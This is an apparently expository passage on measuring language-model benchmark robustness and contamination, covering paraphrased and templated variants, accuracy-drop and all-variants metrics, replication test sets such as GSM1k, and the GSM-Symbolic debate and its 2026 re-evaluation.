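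Rewording can also make a question harder, even when every number stays the same. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a study in which models that had never trained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions, a drop that memorisation can't explain. They propose a control set of questions that have never been public, each with several versions written under the same rules. If a model loses 12 points when the public questions are reworded and 5 points when the control questions are, about 7 points may be due to earlier exposure. This calculation assumes that rewording makes both sets harder by about the same amount. If those amounts could differ by up to 3 points, the effect of exposure could be anywhere from 4 to 10 points, before allowing for sampling error.

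Even a well-matched rewording detects only part of what a model has memorised. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the exact wording of 100 questions. Relative to questions outside the training data, accuracy rose by 25 points on the trained wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. Comparing the original and reworded questions would therefore reveal only about 6 of the 25 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the gain, with a wide interval from 50% to 113%.

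An ambiguous variant may have more than one defensible answer. The poppy seeds in Mara's problem don't affect whether she can sell the rolls, but if the distractor were "Nine of the rolls are burnt", a sensible reader might assume that she couldn't sell those nine. Huang and colleagues had a second annotator check every answer, then reviewed by hand each problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key. Their final set has 279 problems, each in a simple and a hard version. Mirzadeh and colleagues re-examined every variant that fewer than two models had solved. Reviewing problems only when models fail them saves effort, but it can miss a wrong key that matches the models' own mistake.

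A reviewer can answer a question correctly and still find it ambiguous. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions within larger AI systems, two AI reviewers answered 65 questions without seeing the answer key. They got all 65 right but flagged two as possibly ambiguous. Benchmark builders should therefore ask reviewers to answer each question and to say whether it could be read another way.

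Software faults can invalidate a benchmark's results. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes edits that appeared in the displayed prompt but never reached the text used for scoring. The model then receives the same question twice and seems perfectly robust. A model can also seem less robust than it is if it answers correctly in a format that the scoring program can't read. The paper proposes inspecting the text that the scorer actually receives, and accepting a type of edit only if fewer than 20% of its edits fail to reach that text. Where a program extracts the answers, it must also be able to read at least 95% of them.

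### Accuracy drop and relative drop

Suppose a benchmark has n original questions and m variants of each. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with j = 0 for the original. The accuracies on originals and variants are

A₀ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ₀ and A₁ = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ,

where the second sum over j runs from 1 to m. Two common measures follow:

accuracy drop = A₀ − A₁,

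relative drop = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀.

Absolute and relative drops in score can give very different impressions. On the GSM8K variants of Qian and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 36.3% to 17.0%. Both lost between 19 and 20 percentage points, but the relative drop was 24% for GPT-4o and 53% for Mistral 7B. Relative drops make weak models look more fragile because the loss is divided by a lower original score.

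Both measures require the model's accuracy on the same originals that the variants came from. Barker and colleagues generated variants only from problems that GPT-OSS had solved, then measured every model's drop from 100%. Gemma4, a smaller model, solved 74.2% of the GSM8K variants, which they report as a drop of 25.8 points. But Gemma4 had solved only 81.4% of the full set of originals, so it may also have failed some of the 732 selected originals, which means its true drop is unknown and probably smaller.

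The selection also inflates the drop for GPT-OSS. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem and a researcher retests it on only the problems it solved the first time, it will score about 95%. Its score appears to drop five points from 100%, even though the questions are the same.

Some measures account for the size of the edit, such as Golsefid's stability score, which gives more weight to correct answers on variants with more changed characters. But the number of changed characters is a poor guide to difficulty. Rewording Mara's whole problem changes many characters but shouldn't make it harder, while changing how she prices the bags alters only one clause but means the original method no longer works.

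### Worst-case and all-variants accuracy

An average can hide a version of the test on which the model does badly. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score on any complete version:

worst-case accuracy = minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ.

*ABCD* (2026) reports the mean, lowest and highest accuracy across permutations of a benchmark. The lowest score depends on how many versions the researcher tries. If a model with a true accuracy of 90% takes 50 independent tests of 100 questions each, its lowest score will typically be about 83% by chance alone.

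All-variants accuracy is stricter because it looks for the worst version of each question separately:

all-variants accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ yᵢⱼ.

A question's minimum score across versions is 1 only if the model gets every version right. Suppose a model solves half of the questions in the first version of a test and only the other half in the second. Its worst-case accuracy is 50%, but its all-variants accuracy is zero because it gets no question right in both versions.

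Srivastava and colleagues use a measure of this kind, called functional accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if the model gets the original and all three variants right. They define the "reasoning gap" as the relative drop from ordinary accuracy on the originals to functional accuracy, and interpret a gap of zero as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as pure memorisation.

The arithmetic of repeated tests makes that interpretation unsafe. Take a model that scores 96% on each of the four versions and makes its errors independently. The chance that it gets all four versions of a question right is

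0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85.

Its reasoning gap would be (96 − 85) / 96, or about 11.5%, but its accuracy drop would be zero because it does equally well on the originals and the variants. A gap between ordinary and all-variants accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show sensitivity to wording.

If the model failed the same 4% of questions every time, its all-variants accuracy would be 96%. If its errors never fell on the same question twice, it would be 84%. Real errors tend to cluster. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine models on film reviews under 24 conditions, including paraphrases, different examples in the prompt and random characters. The models classified 95% to 97% of the reviews correctly. Independent errors would have left only 33% to 54% of reviews with the same result under all 24 conditions, but the actual share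 was 81% to 94%. (This measure also counts a review as consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.)

### Repeated attempts at the same question

Because a model's replies are partly random, researchers also score repeated attempts at an unchanged question, usually with one of two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The stricter measure requires all k to succeed. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

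pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

all-k success = pᵏ.

If a model has probability p = 0.8 of answering a question correctly on each of k = 4 independent attempts, pass@k (at least one correct answer) is 99.8% and all-k success (every answer correct) is 41%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily recognise a correct answer among several, such as code with a reliable set of tests. It overstates reliability for a user who asks once and acts on the reply.

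Researchers usually collect N attempts, with N at least as large as k, and estimate these values from the number of successes c. The estimates count the possible groups of k attempts:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

all-k success ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is greater than a. Suppose a model gets 6 of 8 attempts right. Of the 70 possible groups of four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of all-four success is 21%, while the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average.

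All-k success on the unchanged question is the baseline for all-variants accuracy. If the model above gets 85% of questions right in all four versions, the researcher can ask each original question four times and measure how often all four answers are right. A result near 85% would mean that changing the wording adds no inconsistency beyond the model's own randomness. A result near 96% would suggest that the changes in wording cause the additional failures.

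*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts about medical triage and adds a second comparison, with an ordinary paraphrase. An edit may shift the answers more than repeated sampling does but no more than any other rewording would. In that case, the result shows that the model is sensitive to prompt wording in general, and gives no reason to attribute the shift to the detail the researchers changed.

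With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between more variants and more attempts at each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) works this out for AI agents that write software. With N variants and K attempts at each, the variance of the estimated average success rate is

σ² / N + w / (NK),

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate across variants and w is the average variance between attempts at the same variant. If the total number of attempts NK is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when K = 1. One attempt at each of many variants is therefore the best way to estimate the average drop. It can't show how much the success rate differs from variant to variant, however, because a single failure could be due to the wording or to chance. Measuring that spread takes at least two attempts at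 each variant.

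## New test sets written to match old ones

Researchers can write new questions instead of altering old ones. They follow the method used to build an existing benchmark as closely as possible, give the same models both tests and compare the scores. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still relies on the same reasoning as the original, whereas a new one can require a different approach. A model that memorised the old answers should do worse on the new test, but so will any model if the new questions are harder.

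Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated these causes by splitting the drop into three parts. Let A and A′ be a model's scores on the old and new tests, and let p and p′ be its true accuracies on the distributions that the two tests came from. Then

A − A′ = (A − p) + (p − p′) + (p′ − A′).

Here A − p is the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy, for example because of contamination or repeated tuning against the test. The term p − p′ is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and p′ − A′ is the sampling error of the new test. Researchers can measure only the total, A − A′, so they have to show that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones before blaming a drop on contamination or overfitting.

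### The ImageNet replication

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period to the original images. Crowdworkers checked the labels following the original instructions. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, enough to keep the sampling error to about one percentage point.

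Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the comparison, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but ranked 64th both times.

If years of tuning against the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact, they tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

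new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. (On CIFAR-10 it was 1.69.) Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered their original scores almost exactly.

They had tried to prevent such a difference by matching each image's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it showed its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains why this can fail. Suppose 8 out of 10 workers accept an image. With so few workers, its true acceptance rate might be 70% or 90%. If the pool contains many more images near 70% than near 90%, the lower rate is more likely, and images that scored 8 out of 10 will have a true average below 80%. The original images were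 selected differently, so the same score can correspond to a higher true rate for them. The two sets can then have the same measured selection frequencies even though the new one is harder.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the same design to GSM8K. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the new answer differed from the original. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 problems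 to bring the two distributions closer.

They then checked the match with people who had not written any of the problems. Given four old problems and one new one, 19 annotators picked the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people had 15 minutes for each test and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. The new problems therefore seem no harder and may be slightly easier, although a timed test of 14 people could miss a difference of a few points.

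The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Mistral and Microsoft Phi families scored lower on GSM1k, and the pattern was weaker in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores 85%, the margin of error on the difference is almost 3 points, so a pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's small drop.

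A model whose score dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much probability each model gives to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. For a text x of c characters, their measure is

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

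where each xᵢ is one of the tokens that make up the text. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. There were exceptions in both directions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops and a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training on automatically scored solution steps may have leaked the reasoning behind GSM8K solutions even if the model never saw the problems. The Llemma models had high values and almost no drop, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Leaked text is therefore only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

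The strongest models kept their scores, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data better, or perhaps because the models had become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

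Simple arithmetic supports them. If a model solves a share p of new problems and has memorised a share m of the old ones, regardless of difficulty, its expected drop is

m(1 − p).

Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the old test and answers other questions correctly with probability p. Its score drops by 10 points on the new test if p = 0.5, but by only 1 point if p = 0.95, which is less than GSM1k's margin of error at that level, about 1.7 points. A test like GSM1k therefore can't show whether a very strong model has seen the old questions, though it can show that having seen them adds little to the score.

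### Questions newer than the model

A new test stays new only while its questions are private or recent. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination in a public software benchmark only eighteen months old. Some projects therefore keep adding new questions and record the date of each one. Researchers can then compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

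*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with programming problems, and LiveBench covers mathematics, coding and data analysis. In 2025, MathArena tested models on new competitions hours or at most a few days after each contest ended, which left developers little time to train on the problems. But later questions may also be harder than earlier ones, so when scores drop after the cutoff, researchers need to check the questions' difficulty, as they would with any other new test.

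GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was because the later problems required harder algorithms. A language model rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same algorithm would still solve each one, and neither model showed a clear drop after its cutoff on the rewritten versions. Harder algorithms should have caused a drop there too, so the models had probably gained from recognising the wording of the older problems.

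The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the same papers can produce a drop or no drop depending on how someone turns them into questions. *Test of Time* also used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a period of 26 months. Eight models did slightly better on questions from after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. Fill-in-the-blank questions copied from abstracts produced the opposite result. Three of the eight models lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points after their cutoffs, and three older models, tested on another collection of papers, lost between 3.5 and 5.3.

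A smaller experiment used 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. The researchers estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. Using questions written by a language model seems to make a memorised paper much less useful to OLMo 2.

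This matters for the most recent results, which come from MathArena's monthly questions about new research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release. Scores for the strongest models also changed little between August and October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 96.5% to 90.4% and Gemini 4 Argon from 82.5% to 83.0%. Each edition has roughly 50 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, fell from 64.9% to 45.7%. But all five models in the comparison did worse in October than in September, which suggests that the October questions were harder.

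The 2026 results show no general gap like the one many models had between the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. But a language model writes the MathArena questions from papers, so consistent scores suggest only that having seen a paper gave the models little advantage. The papers may still have been in the training data.

### Rephrased test questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text. A common filter looks for shared n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. GPT-3's developers used sequences of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch copies but miss paraphrases. The original and reworded versions of Mara's bakery problem share no sequence longer than the four words "in bags of 6". A filter strict enough to catch four shared words would also delete a huge amount of harmless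 text and still miss a German translation.

A filter can instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts of similar meaning, to look for training examples close to a test question. But Arena, an organisation that ranks models by users' preferences, reports that simple paraphrases and translations can get past this method too. If the similarity threshold is too low, the filter deletes many texts that only share a topic with the test, and if it is too high, the filter misses paraphrases.

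Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which they define as examples that teach a model enough to solve a test question even if the wording is different. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces programming contest problems they checked. They then tested seven published filters and standard methods on the duplicates, and none removed more than 6.5%. Together, the seven removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

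Training data can contain a solution to a test problem without the test set having leaked. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written this function many times, so a large collection of code will almost certainly include it. Even so, if a model has trained on that exact task, its success is weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar ones.

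Rephrased test questions can enter training data by accident, as a case from July 2026 shows. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model built by a German consortium and trained partly on paraphrased questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. The developers meant to use only the benchmarks' training questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, has no training questions, but its publishers had labelled the whole test "train". The program that assembled the data relied on that label, so the model trained on paraphrases of the test, including its widely used Diamond subset.

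The scores showed no sign of the problem. GPQA Diamond accuracy rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later stage of training, with no jump when the paraphrases entered the data. Over the same period, accuracy also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. It is unknown how much of the 11-point GPQA gain came from the paraphrases, because measuring that would require training the same model without them. People outside the project found the problem shortly after release by reading the dataset, which they could do only because it was published.

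The developers removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages and published a corrected dataset. They now check each source against a list of approved training sets, which should prevent the same mistake. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this would probably miss paraphrases like these. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the top models score about 95% on that benchmark. Vals AI stopped testing new models on it because the scores were so close to the maximum.

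### What a small drop rules out

If a model scores about the same on a new test that is large enough and as hard as the old one, recall of particular questions can't account for much of its old score. That score could still reflect narrow practice that helps equally on old and new questions of the same type.

Spiesberger and colleagues produced this effect experimentally. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Anyone who used the half without duplicates as a fresh test would have seen no drop and concluded that the score was sound. In another experiment, reworded duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate the researchers had estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11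 points.

Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that Olmo 3 had learned something specific to MuSR. That evidence is weak because the model scored close to chance on the puzzles, so an improvement might not have shown up. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 2 points on the half they came from and by 7 points on the other half.

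Reliance on surface cues can go unnoticed in the same way. The GSM1k annotators worked from GSM8K examples, so a model that uses every number it reads could do equally well on both tests and still make errors when a problem includes an irrelevant number, such as the five small kiwis.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), an earlier study of reading comprehension, extended SQuAD, whose questions are all about Wikipedia paragraphs, to text from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. Human F1 scores fell by 0.1 points on the newspaper text, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Model scores fell substantially more than human scores on two of the three sources, a weakness that new questions about Wikipedia would not have revealed.

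## The same problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published GSM-Symbolic in October 2024. It is the best-known test of whether models can solve familiar problems with unfamiliar details. It has 100 templates made from GSM8K test problems, with 50 variants of each. The variants are divided into 50 tests of 100 questions. Each test has one variant of every template, so all 50 require the same methods.

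The tests covered 21 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every prompt contained eight solved examples. All the models except OpenAI's two o1 models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token and so removes deliberate randomness from the replies.

Twenty-two of the 25 models averaged lower scores on the variants than on the 100 original problems, but the size of the drop differed widely. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, with Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst results about 15 points apart.

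### Names, numbers and extra clauses

To find out which changes mattered, Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with only new names (of people, places, foods and currencies) and versions with only new numbers. With new names, models' scores still varied from test to test, but their averages stayed close to their original scores. New numbers lowered the averages and widened the spread, and changing both lowered the averages further.

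They also varied the length of the problems by removing one clause from each template, adding one, or adding two. With two added clauses, for example, the price of a phone call drops again after 25 minutes and the call then qualifies for a discount. The table shows the accuracy of six models in percent.

| Model | Originals | One clause fewer | Standard variants | One clause more | Two clauses more |
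|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Extra clauses lowered the smaller models' scores far more than new numbers did. Some decline is unavoidable, since every added step is another chance to make a mistake. But if each clause carried the same risk, a model would keep the same fraction of its previous score each time. Phi-3.5-mini kept 94% at the first increase in length, 79% at the second and 69% at the third. Either the model became less accurate per step as problems grew longer, or the later clauses were harder. For instance, a discount that applies only above a certain total is more complicated than a second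 price. Mirzadeh and colleagues caution that one clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

Problem length made almost no difference to o1-preview's accuracy. The model scored higher on problems with an extra clause (95.4%) than on the standard variants (92.7%), so its 3.3-point drop from the original problems to the standard variants is weak evidence that new numbers lower its accuracy.

Training on the longer problems didn't help much either. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, built from a separate set of 50 templates. The model's accuracy rose slightly on other problems with one added clause but fell on problems with two.

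They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which excludes recalling a solution or imitating steps seen before. They hypothesise that the language models of the time could not reason logically in this sense and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. Their conclusion is slightly more cautious, calling the models' reasoning fragile and possibly "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning". They base this partly on a further set of problems with irrelevant statements added, on which even o1-preview did much worse.

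### Repeated figures in the published table

The full table of results contains an apparent error. Seven models appear in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. In five of these seven pairs, the two versions have the same average and standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic, to the last digit. Five such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

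The matching pairs are Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b, Gemma2-2b, Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b, each with its instruction-tuned version. When Długosz and colleagues reran all ten models in 2026, the instruction-tuned model came closer to the published figure in every pair. For Llama3-8b, the published average is 74.6%, while in the new run the base model scored 47.4% and the instruction-tuned one 69.9%. The table therefore probably lists the instruction-tuned results twice.

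Two of the most striking changes in the table are in these rows. Gemma-7b appears to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b appears to gain 13.6 points from new numbers. In the new run, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama3-8b lost 7.6.

### How much variation should one expect?

In a 2025 critique in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov object to treating the variation between the 50 tests as surprising. Each test has only 100 questions, so for a model that gets 88 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 93%, even if nothing is wrong with its reasoning.

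The same calculation accounts for Phi-3.5-mini's 15-point spread. If its answers were independent and each had an 82.1% chance of being right, the best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically be about 17 points apart.

Ivanova and colleagues also dispute the claim that growing variation on longer problems is a sign of pattern matching. The variance of a score is greatest when accuracy is 50%, so scores spread out as accuracy falls towards that level. This explains only part of the increase. For Phi-3.5-mini, the binomial formula predicts standard deviations of 3.3, 3.8, 4.8 and 5.0 points as the problems get longer, but the published values rise considerably faster, from 2.0 to 3.4, 5.4 and 6.3.

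They then tested whether each model's drop was larger than chance would produce, treating the originals and the variants as two separate samples. Three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model) did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are among the repeated rows, so only two of these four results are reliable.

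But this kind of test can easily miss a real drop. With only 100 originals, a model that scores 88% has to lose more than 6 points for the difference to be significant, and Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9. Pairing each original with its own variants would have made the test more sensitive, but the published results don't include answers to individual questions. When Ivanova and colleagues tested seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline, with a two-sided p-value of 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest.

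### Whether the new numbers are harder

A real decline could also come simply from harder arithmetic. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as their example, the solver has to work out how many of a woman's toys are bouncy balls. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original problem, and most of its variants require arithmetic with larger numbers.

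Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect by giving two models plain additions such as 147 + 562 and measuring how accuracy fell as the numbers gained digits and required more carrying. They applied the result to the three operations in the toy problem, assuming that subtraction is as hard as addition. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 86.6% of the time with ranges close to the original numbers and 82.1% of the time with the published ranges. Harder arithmetic could therefore lower its accuracy on this template by 4.5 points even if it set up every calculation correctly. Its measured drop on the whole benchmark was 5.9 points. For the instruction-tuned Llama3-8b, the estimated drop from harder arithmetic was only 0.8 points.

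This estimate comes from a single template, and other templates may have ranges closer to the originals. It also assumes that a model adds as badly within a written solution as when asked only for a sum.

Mirzadeh and colleagues examined the second point in an appendix. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and checked whether the two sides of each equation were equal. The model got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K, 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic and 97.1% on problems with two added clauses. They concluded that arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the large drops on the longer problems.

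A rough calculation supports them on the longer problems, but the objection may partly hold on the standard ones. Suppose a solution to an original problem or a standard variant contains four equations, and any wrong equation makes the answer wrong. The chance of getting all four right is 95.7% (0.989⁴) on GSM8K and 93.4% (0.983⁴) on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic slips would account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost. If problems with two added clauses take six equations, the chance falls to 83.8% (0.971⁶). That is a drop of about 10 points from the standard variants, but the model's accuracy fell by 37 points. Most of its errors on long problems must have come from setting up the wrong calculation.

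### The reply from Mirzadeh and colleagues

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they have a different idea of what reasoning should look like. To illustrate, they describe a pupil who can solve all grade-school problems and no high-school problems. On a test with ten of each, the pupil will always score 10. A statistician who models each answer as a fair coin toss will also predict an average of 10, but will wrongly expect the score to vary.

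By the same argument, a model that truly understands a problem should solve every variant of it, and one that doesn't should fail them all. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore compare a model's answer to each variant with its answer to the original. If only the names change, a true reasoner that solved the original would always solve the variant, but Gemma2-9b did not always do so. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people also slip occasionally, but believe this is very rare on simple problems with pencil and paper.

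The argument is reasonable for names. Greedy decoding produces little random variation, so if a model solves a problem about one person and fails the same problem about another, the change of name probably caused the failure. A single failure of this kind shows that an irrelevant detail can affect the answer, but not how often it does. For numbers, the standard is too strict, because it requires perfect arithmetic as well as a correct method.

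Mirzadeh and colleagues also defend their significance test, which found a difference for most models. The test compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the score on the original questions, and treats the original score as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the average variant score is about half a point, so a difference of 5.9 points looks highly significant.

But the original numbers are only one possible set for these 100 problems. If they were no easier than the others, the score on the originals would vary as much as the score on any single test, which has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A score at least that high would occur by chance in about 4% of tests, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The fact that many other models' scores also dropped adds little, because all the models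 answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have convenient numbers, every model would benefit.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues settled some of these questions by repeating the experiment on 20 of the 21 open-weight models. They analysed the individual answers with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The effect was statistically significant in eight models.

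Seven of those eight lost between 7 and 9 points. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 20, going from 60.0% to 39.7%. With 20 models tested at the usual 5% level, one result will probably appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

The numbers in the variants were larger than those in the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared every integer written in digits in the two sets and found that the share below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported more three-digit answers in the variants but no significant increase in the overall range.

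To find out how much this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where the sum runs over all the integers n in the text. Mara's original problem, with the numbers 11, 48, 6 and 4, has γ = 4.1. The variant with 72, 8, 5 and 17 has γ = 4.7. They then added this score to the regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · V + c · γ + u.

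As before, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. The coefficient c measures the effect of larger numbers, and b now measures any effect that remains when an original and a variant have numbers of similar size.

After the adjustment, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models, including Phi-3.5-mini. That model's odds of solving a variant were 0.33 times its odds of solving the original before the adjustment, and 0.59 times afterwards. So larger numbers explain part of its drop, as Ivanova and colleagues had suspected. They may not explain all of it, since 0.59 is still well below 1 and a test with only 100 originals has limited power to detect a remaining effect. In all eight models, the adjusted odds were lower for variants than for originals.

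### Different causes in different models

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other kinds of prompt. One reworded the solved examples. Another divided each solution into the given quantities, the quantity to find and the calculation. The last two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic.

Phi-2's drop persisted with both text prompts and disappeared with both code prompts. With the simpler code prompt, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. Its main weakness therefore seems to be arithmetic with larger numbers. It could usually work out which operations to perform.

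Gemma-2b, the smallest of the eight models, may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Its drop in accuracy on the variants persisted with the reworded examples but disappeared once the prompt made it list the quantities first. The evidence is mixed, however, because most of this change came from the model getting worse at the originals. Between those two prompts, accuracy on the originals fell from 21.0% to 12.0%, while accuracy on the variants rose from 10.9% to 14.5%.

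For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a Mistral model specialised in mathematics, the drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and adjusting for larger numbers did not remove it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than reliance on patterns from training. Llama-3-8B had trouble with the new text formats themselves. With the structured prompt, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 16%, and it often returned no answer.

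These diagnoses are hypotheses based on the models' answers, and nobody has checked them by examining the models' internals. A format that resembles a model's training data may also help it for reasons unrelated to arithmetic or memory. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a single explanation fits all 20 models.

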